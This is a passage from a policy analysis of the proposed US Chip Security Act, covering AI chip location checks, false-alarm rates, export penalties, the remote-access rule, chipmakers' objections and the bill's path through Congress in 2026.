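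Grunewald therefore proposes private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and importers would have to hire. They could be accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, or chip manufacturers. He estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could start the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. But an importer with something to hide would prefer an auditor who finds nothing. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor who failed to follow it, but it would need to repeat some inspections itself to know whether the auditors were inspecting properly.

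### What a sworn statement is worth

If a company signs a statement that all its chips are accounted for, an investigator who later finds some missing can show that the company made a false declaration. This gives a large company with assets in the United States a strong reason to check its inventory before signing, but it gives almost no reason to a shell company that plans to disappear.

Officials and exporters can check some statements without visiting anyone. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a buyer's declared use of the chips with corporate records and other public information. A newly formed trading company that orders 300 AI servers for its own research would stand out. They also suggest automated searches of company filings for hidden links to restricted firms. Both methods are most useful before a sale, because they cannot show what a buyer later does with the chips. A company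 with a genuine business could pass both checks and still divert some of the chips.

The June amendment addresses part of this problem by limiting who can make the statements. Sworn statements best suit large American cloud companies, which would have much to lose from a false one. Much of the known smuggling went through small foreign firms, for which Commerce would have to rely on pings or inspections.

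### A million chips and a 1 per cent error rate

The work needed to follow up alarms depends on how many are false. The numbers below are invented, except the diverted share, which is loosely based on a claim by Nvidia. After the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 banned B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, an Nvidia spokesperson said recent court cases showed diversion of "less than one half of one percent" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found, so the true share could be higher.

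Suppose one million exported chips must answer pings, and smugglers have taken 5,000 of them, or 0.5 per cent. Every diverted chip fails every check, and 1 per cent of the other 995,000 fail by mistake. The first round produces 14,950 alarms, of which 9,950 are false. An official who picked an alarm at random would have a two-thirds chance of investigating an honest owner, even though the check passes 99 per cent of the chips that were not diverted.

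The usual remedy is to repeat the check and act only on chips that keep failing. If the errors are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, only 1 per cent of the wrongly flagged chips fail again each time. But some causes of error, such as an indirect network route, persist. The last two columns of the table show what happens if half of the compliant chips that fail the first check have a permanent fault of this kind.

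| Failures in a row | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged, independent errors | Share of alarms that are false | Honest chips flagged, half the errors permanent | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,950 | 67% | 9,950 | 67% |
| 2 | 5,000 | about 100 | 2% | about 5,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 5,000 | about 1 | under 0.1% | about 4,975 | 50% |

If errors are independent from one check to the next, a third check removes almost every false alarm, but if faults are permanent, it is barely better than the second and further checks don't help. The published studies do not establish which case is closer to the truth for AI chips. It therefore makes sense to repeat the check a few times over several days, then try another method, such as using a different landmark or calling the owner.

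The result also depends heavily on how common smuggling is. If smugglers had diverted only 500 of the million chips, about 95 per cent of first alarms would be false. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce this to about 17 per cent. So if Nvidia is right that diversion is rare, repeat checks matter even more. The example also assumes that every diverted chip fails, which favours the check. If a smuggler could make a chip pass one time in ten, requiring three failures in a row would miss about 27 per cent of that smuggler's chips.

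### From an alarm to a penalty

Once a chip has failed several checks, somebody has to ask the owner why. The work this takes depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips, because chips in the same data centre share a connection. If that connection is bad, thousands may fail together, and the owner could explain them all in a single phone call. The owner might report a new firewall, a repair or a lawful sale, and support this with invoices or a signed reply from the chip.

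If the explanation is poor, BIS or an auditor could ask for a video inspection and then visit. At about $3,000 a visit, inspecting 100 suspicious data centres would cost $300,000. Visiting for each of the 14,950 first alarms would cost about $45 million, far more than the landmark network. The savings from a cheap location check therefore depend on resolving most alarms without a visit.

If the inspector finds empty racks, BIS can look for whoever moved the chips and penalise any company that broke the rules. According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), the maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation. A server with eight H100s would cost more than that at the $50,000 per chip that the Malaysian buyer was to pay. The Export Control Reform Act also allows a fine of twice the transaction's value if that is larger, so the fine on a $120 million order could be up to $240 million.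 Still, David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, says companies too often treat its penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". He wants Congress to raise the $374,000 limit to the $1.2 million allowed under the law on arms exports.

BIS also wants the time limit for bringing a case extended from five years to ten, which would help with slow investigations of shell companies. Even so, the American exporter, which may have done nothing wrong, is the easiest company for BIS to fine. The shell company may no longer exist, and the chips would keep running in China. An early alarm is valuable mainly because it could stop the next shipment to the same buyer.

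### When the chips stay put and the customer is Chinese

A chip can pass every location check while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. According to a CSET analysis described in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), timing can hardly place a chip more precisely than within about 20 kilometres, even in the best conditions, but a system accurate to one metre would still not show who was using the chip.

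An on-site inspector who only counted servers would miss this too. Renting also avoids the crates, false labels and customs forms that have exposed smugglers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres in neighbouring countries grew in the mid-2020s to serve Chinese companies, which appeared free to rent the chips they could not buy. By early 2026 Congress was increasingly interested in restricting such access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

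BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power for chip controls. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

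The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share computing resources, and renting through an intermediary still counts. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so an operator that starts to provide this much access to a Chinese company needs a licence even if no chips move. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot safely ignore strong signs that a customer is renting to China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

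Enforcement depends largely on what companies say about their customers. The supplier has to ask the data centre whether its customers have Chinese owners, and the data centre has to ask the customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead. This will probably stop well-known Chinese companies from renting in their own names. But a front company that can hide its owner when it buys chips could also do so when it rents them. Avellar and Grunewald warn that searches of ownership records work as a screen before a sale but not as continuous monitoring. A location check could help only a little, by confirming that the data centre has the chips it reports.

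The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. According to National Law Review, BIS now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. A company challenging the new rule could ask why BIS backed the bill if the rentals were already prohibited.

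## Why did chipmakers object, and how strong are their objections?

Chipmakers and their trade groups argued that the tracking technology behind the Chip Security Act was unproven, that it could make chips less secure, and that foreign customers might buy Chinese chips to avoid it. The claim that the technology is unproven has weakened most, because Nvidia has since built its own tracking tool. The security objection is strong against a kill switch but much weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location. The claim about losing foreign customers is the hardest to judge, because neither side has published evidence of how buyers would react.

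### Is it feasible?

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill. According to Transformer, they called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a thorough review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress passed anything. In March 2026 SIA's president, John Neuffer, said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* that the group could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

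Companies could not obey the law if the technology were infeasible, which is a different complaint from its being untested. If it is only untested, they could obey, but nobody would know how many smugglers it would catch or how many honest owners it would trouble.

The evidence goes against the first complaint. According to TechRider, independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that they agreed with Representative Bill Foster that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The CAIS Action Fund's reply to the industry quotes Nvidia itself calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

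The trade groups' second complaint, that the technology should first be "validated at a global deployment scale", is stronger. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the companies oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology won't work. That is a fair answer to a demand for worldwide proof. But the trade groups also said that demonstrations in controlled settings reveal little about real data centres, and the fund's main evidence is a set of such demonstrations, using prototypes on H100s. Commerce could avoid the Catch-22 by starting in one or two countries and publishing the error rates before expanding.

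Nvidia has also questioned whether there is enough smuggling to justify the trouble. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that the publicly alleged diversion, if the allegations are true, equals about a quarter of what China made at home or imported legally. Nvidia's claim would be easier to defend if it covered only the cases that prosecutors have proved.

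### What did Nvidia tell Congress in private?

Two reports from November 2026 conflict on whether Nvidia has said it can track its chips. MIT Technology Review reported Foster's claim that Nvidia had privately told him it could. Former congressional staffers told Semafor that Nvidia had said the opposite in 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's summary of Semafor's report, they recalled the company saying that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool the system even then. One of them said a committee had spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

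Neither account comes with a supporting document. Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account, which helps his case for the bill he co-sponsors. The former staffers are unnamed, and at least some of them worked on the legislation that Nvidia was resisting.

Both accounts could be true, because Nvidia's engineers and lobbyists may have spoken at different times or answered different questions. An engineer would probably say yes if asked whether software could tell roughly which country a chip was in. A lobbyist could still honestly say no if asked whether Nvidia could locate every chip, including those whose owners were hiding them.

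The reported claim about entirely new technology is harder to defend, because Nvidia spent part of 2025 showing customers a version of what it had reportedly told Congress it could not build. The location software, which Reuters revealed in December 2025, used security features already in Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately for months, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

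One former staffer accused Nvidia of lying. Showing that would require establishing when the conversations took place and whether Nvidia's representatives knew about the software, and neither is public. The warning that smugglers could fool the system is better supported, at least for a tool that relies on internet addresses, though a signed and timed reply is much harder to fake.

SIA's doubts add less support to Nvidia's than they seem to. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has sat on the association's board since 2018. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports a former SIA official's account that Teter came to dominate it and that people grew frustrated because SIA "would just be echoing what Nvidia was saying". An Nvidia spokesperson described Teter as forthright and respectful. SIA spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, and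 Nvidia's own spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million.

The official is anonymous, and chipmakers such as AMD have their own reasons to dislike the bill. Still, if a legislator heard the same doubts from Nvidia and SIA, those may not have been two independent opinions.

### Would a location check create a back door?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post arguing that its chips should never contain kill switches, spyware or back doors, which are hidden ways past a system's normal security. He wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). He argued that a back door is a weakness whoever it was built for, because hackers and hostile governments will look for it too.

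Security specialists have made this argument for decades, and it is a good one. But the bill did not require a kill switch, as Export Compliance Daily pointed out. Reber still had some reason to worry, because the study that the May 2025 bills called for could have led to one.

In a piece for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, Luke O'Grady made a fuller case against the bill as introduced. He noted that chipmakers sell the same products to American and allied governments, armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure, so a flaw in the security mechanism would expose friendly systems as well as smuggled ones. An attacker might use it to locate, disrupt or disable sensitive machines. If the chips ran medical or safety equipment without a backup, people could die. Old chips would keep the flaw as long as they stayed in service, even if Congress later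 changed the law.

O'Grady cites the Clipper chip of 1993 as a precedent, and CNAS had also treated it as a warning. Officials repeatedly said the chip was secure, but a year later a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the feature that gave the government access, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

Most of these dangers arise only if an outsider can control the chip. A chip that answers pings has to send a signed reply, but it doesn't have to carry out any other instruction. An attacker who took over a landmark server could learn roughly where chips were, or record false times for them. An attacker who stole a chip's private key could impersonate that chip. Neither attack would make it possible to stop a chip from computing.

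A kill switch would stop a chip when it received a shutdown order or failed to receive permission to keep running. An attacker who stole the key that authorised shutdowns could switch off every chip that accepted it, and a software fault could do the same. The operating licences that CNAS and RAND studied carry a similar risk, so O'Grady's argument applies much more strongly to them than to pings.

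The comparison to the Clipper chip is also weak for location pings. The government's access to the Clipper chip was dangerous because it exposed the content of private messages, but a location check does not need to read what a chip is computing.

Pings still carry some risk. The software that answers them has to accept messages from outside the data centre, and a programming error could let an attacker into the host computer. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the check could use the secure channels Nvidia already uses for attestation and run in software that owners could see and control. That would keep the added risk small. But the bill left the choice of method to others, so its supporters can't promise that every chipmaker would use this one.

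Reber's post itself distinguished between the two kinds of feature. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and offers this as proof that pings are harmless. But that statement covers only features the user controls, and a smuggler would turn off any check that the user fully controlled. A useful check therefore has to take some control away from the owner, if only by making the owner explain why a chip has stopped responding. Such a check isn't a backdoor, but it gives the user less control than an ordinary software option does.

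The fund overstates the bill's privacy protections. It says that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, and that the bill does not permit government surveillance. But every version of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of where exported chips are and who is using them. Such a record is much less intrusive than reading a customer's data, though a foreign customer could still reasonably object to being in it.

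Critics also feared that a modest location check would lead to stronger controls. Some technology policy experts made this argument in 2025, Export Compliance Daily reported, and Foster has given them grounds for it. Before the bill came out, he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would propose a stricter law the following year, requiring each advanced processor to verify its operating licence, according to Infobae. At least one sponsor therefore sees location checks as a first step, but this is a poor reason to reject them because Congress would have to pass the stricter law separately.

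### China's questions to Nvidia

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, called Nvidia in to discuss what it described as serious security issues with the H20 chip. Washington had agreed weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Reber's post was part of Nvidia's response.

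Transformer reported that the tracking bill appeared to have fuelled the Chinese authorities' concerns. If so, the episode supports the industry in one respect, because a foreign regulator was already questioning chips on sale in its country even though Congress had not passed the bill and neither version required a kill switch. Transformer explained that back doors and tracking were the same problem for Nvidia, because both could cost it the trust of overseas customers. Explaining why pings are technically harmless would do little to reassure a customer who doesn't trust the American government.

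But China is a poor guide to how other buyers would react. Its government wants Chinese companies to rely less on foreign chips and was reportedly trying to triple domestic production of AI chips within a year, so it had its own reasons to cast doubt on Nvidia's chips. The bill also can't explain Nvidia's losses in China, because no tracking law was in force when they happened. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and he blamed American policy, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The American controls that had cut Nvidia's sales were bans on the chips themselves.

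### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

The larger commercial worry is about customers in countries where American companies can still sell. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives said in November 2026 that the chip measures before Congress would discourage export deals, particularly if tracking became mandatory. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, has argued that the measures could undermine American competitiveness.

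DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes the argument more carefully. It accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that if the government requires it, buyers may conclude that Washington is tightening its hold on American AI technology and start to doubt whether that technology is secure, reliable and private. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* similarly warns that a badly calibrated law could erode the trust on which American dominance in chips depends.

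This is plausible, particularly for foreign governments and banks, which may care more about who can demand the data than about how a ping works. But Nvidia has weakened the objection by announcing that foreign neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence, which collects far more information than a location check would. Huang cited the requirement to senators in December 2026 as one of Nvidia's steps against smuggling, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). If neoclouds accept Nvidia's rule, a law requiring a less intrusive check should not drive many of them away. If they start to leave, the industry will have evidence for its objection, which it has lacked so far.

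Customers who wanted to stop buying American chips would also need another supplier. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, was still far behind American companies in quality and scale. But Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wrote in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. This growth suggests that Huawei may have more to export in a few years. It doesn't show that customers elsewhere have chosen Huawei to avoid being tracked, because American companies cannot offer their best chips in China.

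Huang made a related argument to House members in December 2026, saying that restrictions on American suppliers can give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and develop rival standards, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. This is a serious argument against banning chip sales to China, but the Chip Security Act does not ban any sales. If location checks made the US government more willing to permit exports to other countries, they might help Nvidia compete with Huawei there.

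### The satellite precedent

Tiahrt supports his case with a law he voted for. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the annual defence bill to put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free". The State and Defense departments concluded that the restrictions were harming American industry and national security. But the rules were in a statute, so only Congress could relax them, and it took nearly 15 years to do so.

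The comparison shows how a security measure can permanently push buyers and suppliers away from American products. It also shows the danger of writing technical rules into a defence bill that Congress may not revisit for years.

Tiahrt's satellite precedent fits the Chip Security Act only loosely. The 1998 law treated commercial satellites as weapons, which made every foreign sale harder. The advanced chips that the Act covers are already under export control, and the Act would add a way to check where they went. Foreign manufacturers could also build satellites without American parts, while no foreign company can yet match Nvidia's quality and scale. Tiahrt was arguing against three bills, including one to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the precedent fits that one better.

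### The companies that want the law

In June 2026, six tracking companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. They predicted that it would lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that better verification would reassure chipmakers and customers that they were obeying the export rules, and so make them more willing to do large deals.

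These companies stand to gain from a law that requires chipmakers to verify locations, since it would create demand for what they sell. The headline's "industry support" slightly overstates the backing, which came from potential suppliers of the technology, while the main trade groups for the companies that would have to use it remained opposed. SIA's members also have money at stake, and neither side has supported its prediction with sales figures or a survey of buyers.

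The best argument for the six companies' view is that chipmakers face restrictions either way. The CAIS Action Fund argues that when officials can't tell honest buyers from smugglers, they have to either tolerate smuggling or restrict whole regions. BIS chose to restrict a region in November 2026, with its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Southeast Asia had become a massive smuggling hub. A legitimate cloud company in Johor now needs a licence partly because other companies diverted their chips, and answering a few pings would be a small burden by comparison.

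That argument works only if BIS approves licences faster in return. A location check could give officials a reason to approve the Johor company sooner, but the June 2026 amendment does not require them to. Without a commitment to faster approval, exporters could face both the licence requirement and the location check, and BIS could choose whether to speed up the six companies' approvals.

### Which objections did the March 2026 text meet?

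Neuffer's statement came out about three weeks before the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the bill's text. The new version addressed several of the industry's complaints, some only partly.

| Objection | What the committee's text did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Many data centres have no internet connection | Accepted physical checks as well as technical ones | Commerce must decide how often inspectors visit, and whether they give notice |
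| On-chip mechanisms may be infeasible | Required reliable verification only as far as practicable | Commerce decides what is practicable |
| The technology is untested | Doubled the main deadline to one year | No field trial or maximum error rate |
| The law could lead to kill switches | Did not require them, and made later mechanisms optional | No outright ban |
| Customers may buy elsewhere | Allowed a waiver if the rules could harm US competitiveness | Buyers may distrust even a mild requirement |

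SIA's objection to "blanket mandates" for "on-chip mechanisms" no longer applies to the bill, because a company might comply through inspections alone. Tiahrt was still quoting the objection months later as though it applied. The waiver also addresses part of his satellite argument, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the requirements without waiting for Congress.

The committee's text added to the reporting burden that trade groups had complained about in 2025, because an unresolved failed check is now enough to require a report to the government. The size of that burden now depends on the technology's error rate, which nobody has measured, so the objection that the technology is untested matters more than it did under the original bill.

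The June amendment came closer to what the trade groups had asked for, because it put a study before the main requirement and let Commerce decide whether to impose the reporting duty. But the groups had wanted NIST to lead the review, with technical experts from the industry taking part. Under the amendment, Commerce would both write the rules and judge whether the technology was ready.

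## What happened to the bill in Congress?

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet voted on the final package. The Chip Security Act had made almost no progress in its first ten months. It then cleared a House committee with no votes against it, and eight months later a scandal at Nvidia made it much harder to remove from the defence bill.

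### Ten months without a vote

The bill always had support from both parties. Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025, and the House version followed a week later. The House bill's original sponsors were the Republicans Bill Huizenga, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood, the Democrats Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, and the two leaders of the House committee on China, according to Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

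Most bills in Congress never get a vote, however many sponsors they have, because party leaders and committee chairs control the timetable. The chip industry opposed the Chip Security Act, and the Trump administration was loosening its limits on chip sales to China for much of 2025. The usual way around this is to attach a bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Huizenga prepared a version for the NDAA in August 2025, but it did not become law that year. Another chip bill got much further, and its defeat showed the obstacles the Chip Security Act would face.

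### The GAIN AI precedent

The GAIN AI Act, by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, had nothing to do with tracking. It would have put American buyers first in the queue for advanced chips. As Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* explains, a chipmaker that wanted an export licence would have had to certify four things:

- it had offered the chips to American customers first;
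- it had no backlog of American orders, and the export would not create one;
- foreign customers were not getting better prices or terms;
- the foreign buyer would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside its own home market.

The Senate included GAIN AI in its defence bill, which it passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). In the House, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi proposed a similar measure but could not get a floor vote. So only the Senate's bill contained GAIN AI when negotiators from the two chambers met to agree on a single text, and they dropped it. Eastland reported that Nvidia had led the lobbying against it with the White House's backing. In the same week that the House passed the final defence bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

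A year later, in December 2026, Jensen Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill to that effect. He also reminded Huang that Huang had told reporters at the Capitol the bill was "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he didn't recall the remark and didn't know the details of the bill.

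The White House had less reason to fight the Chip Security Act than GAIN AI, because only GAIN AI would have directly reduced Nvidia's sales. Still, GAIN AI's failure showed that a large Senate majority could not protect a chip provision from a few negotiators under pressure from the president.

### Why the House committee acted in March 2026

The H200 decision pushed some Republicans towards legislation. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing certain chip exports to China and other countries of concern. In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that accused the bill of limiting Trump's authority. Mast told Sacks he was free to advise the president to sell H200s to China, and said his own advice was the opposite (Newsmax,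 *GOP Rift*, 2026). Mast's committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 that month (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

The committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, days after prosecutors announced charges over the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers. Mandate's *HR-3447-119* records the vote as 42 to 0.

The charges probably helped, since they gave members a recent and very large example of what the bill was meant to detect, but they can't explain the whole result. The committee was voting on a replacement text that accepted inspections and company statements as well as pings, changes drafters had been working on since the previous July. By March, a member could vote for the bill without believing that every chip could or should report its location. The bill also didn't ban any sales, so a Republican could support it without opposing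 Trump's decision on the H200. The better text, the committee's existing dispute with the White House over chips, and the timing of the indictment all favored the bill, but the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

### Was it in the Senate's defence bill?

A committee vote only makes a bill available to the full House, and the sponsors again tried to attach theirs to the NDAA. Huizenga filed the text as an amendment to the House defence bill on 28 June 2026. The House passed that bill in July by 216 votes to 212, almost entirely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The bill seems not to have included Huizenga's amendment. Kasanmascheff found nothing in it comparable to the Senate's proposed chip ban, and when the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, later named the chip provisions he wanted to keep, he referred to the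 Senate's version.

Accounts of the Senate's version conflict. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, a South China Morning Post report of 11 November carried by The Korea Times, stated that the Senate's version "already includes" three chip bills: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Kasanmascheff wrote that the ban on chip exports was in a proposed amendment as of 23 November.

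The documents favour the second account. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its bill on 15 June, and the text appears in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Its Indo-Pacific provisions include a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips contribute to China's military capabilities, which would not restrict anything. A month later the Office of Senator Jim Banks posted a news item, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which cited multiple sources who said that all three bills would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together for adoption on the floor. Adding the bills that way would have had little point if the committee's text had already contained them.

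The Senate may never have voted on the package. On 14 July, Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own version. Jeffries and the South China Morning Post probably used "the Senate version" loosely, to mean what senior senators wanted in the final law.

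The Chip Security Act was in a weaker formal position than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier, when the full Senate had passed the bill containing it. Its position depended on what a few leaders would agree to in private. But it had reached that point by July, more than three months before the scandal broke.

### The Megaspeed investigation and Huang's resignation

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. He acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and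 colleagues, 2026).

The spying claim remains an allegation, which NPR said it had not independently verified and the Chinese foreign ministry called unfounded. Jensen Huang said in written testimony that he never believed she was a spy. For export policy, the government's handling of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer already suspected of diverting chips, mattered more.

According to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In 2025 officials inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, after which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The New York Times reported that Commerce handed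 the case over after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the department, which the joint statement did not mention. A Commerce spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. The order of events doesn't show that Nvidia influenced the decision, and moving a serious case to criminal prosecutors does not benefit the suspect. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Members of both parties nevertheless criticised the administration's record, and on 19 November Mast gave them more evidence by releasing licensing records. According to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), the records showed that by 11 May Commerce had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has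 linked to China's military. None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia later made what it called limited, authorised shipments and then stopped. Legal sales are a separate issue from smuggling, but the records made it harder for the administration to argue that Congress should leave chip exports to the executive.

### How the politics changed

As of July, the administration had not taken a public position on the three bills. By 9 November, according to Mast, the White House had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. Officials had also given technical comments on the Match Act. Neither step was an endorsement, and some in the administration still wanted Congress to go no further. On 20 November, a few days after Commerce issued its rule on remote access, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the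 proper chip restrictions are in place".

The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and that Senate Republican leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. Jeffries promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cited Huang's reinstatement as a reason for Congress to act. Foster shared the news of Nvidia's internal investigation and wrote that it was time to get his bill "across the finish line".

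Nvidia had led the successful campaign against GAIN AI, but it was now badly placed to run another. For part of November it was without its chief executive, who had been its main link to Trump. On 30 November it announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its tracking tool and said it backed legislation to give the remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The next day, Representative Gregory Meeks told reporters that Huang had accepted, in nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang repeated this in public on 3 December.

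The midterm elections, which fell in the same fortnight as the scandal, also affected the outcome. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle chip policy on their own terms before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The scandal seems to have mattered most by making it politically harder to remove bills that senior senators had already chosen to include. Opponents still tried to keep them out. Five days after Huang resigned, former congressman Todd Tiahrt used Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to ask for a defence bill without any of the three.

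Much of the anger was about the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed and the H200, yet the June text of the Chip Security Act leaves most of the important decisions to Commerce.

### The position in early December

Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened the public hearing with Huang. His committee oversees export controls in the Senate, and according to Eastland's sources he was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. The Chip Security Act and two other bills would go into the defence bill.

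The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The ban was two years in an earlier version, 18 months in the July package and permanent in a November draft. The act also covers remote access by Chinese AI firms. The Match Act would press allies to restrict the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron sell to China, and would apply American controls abroad after a period of negotiation. Negotiators softened it slightly, so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

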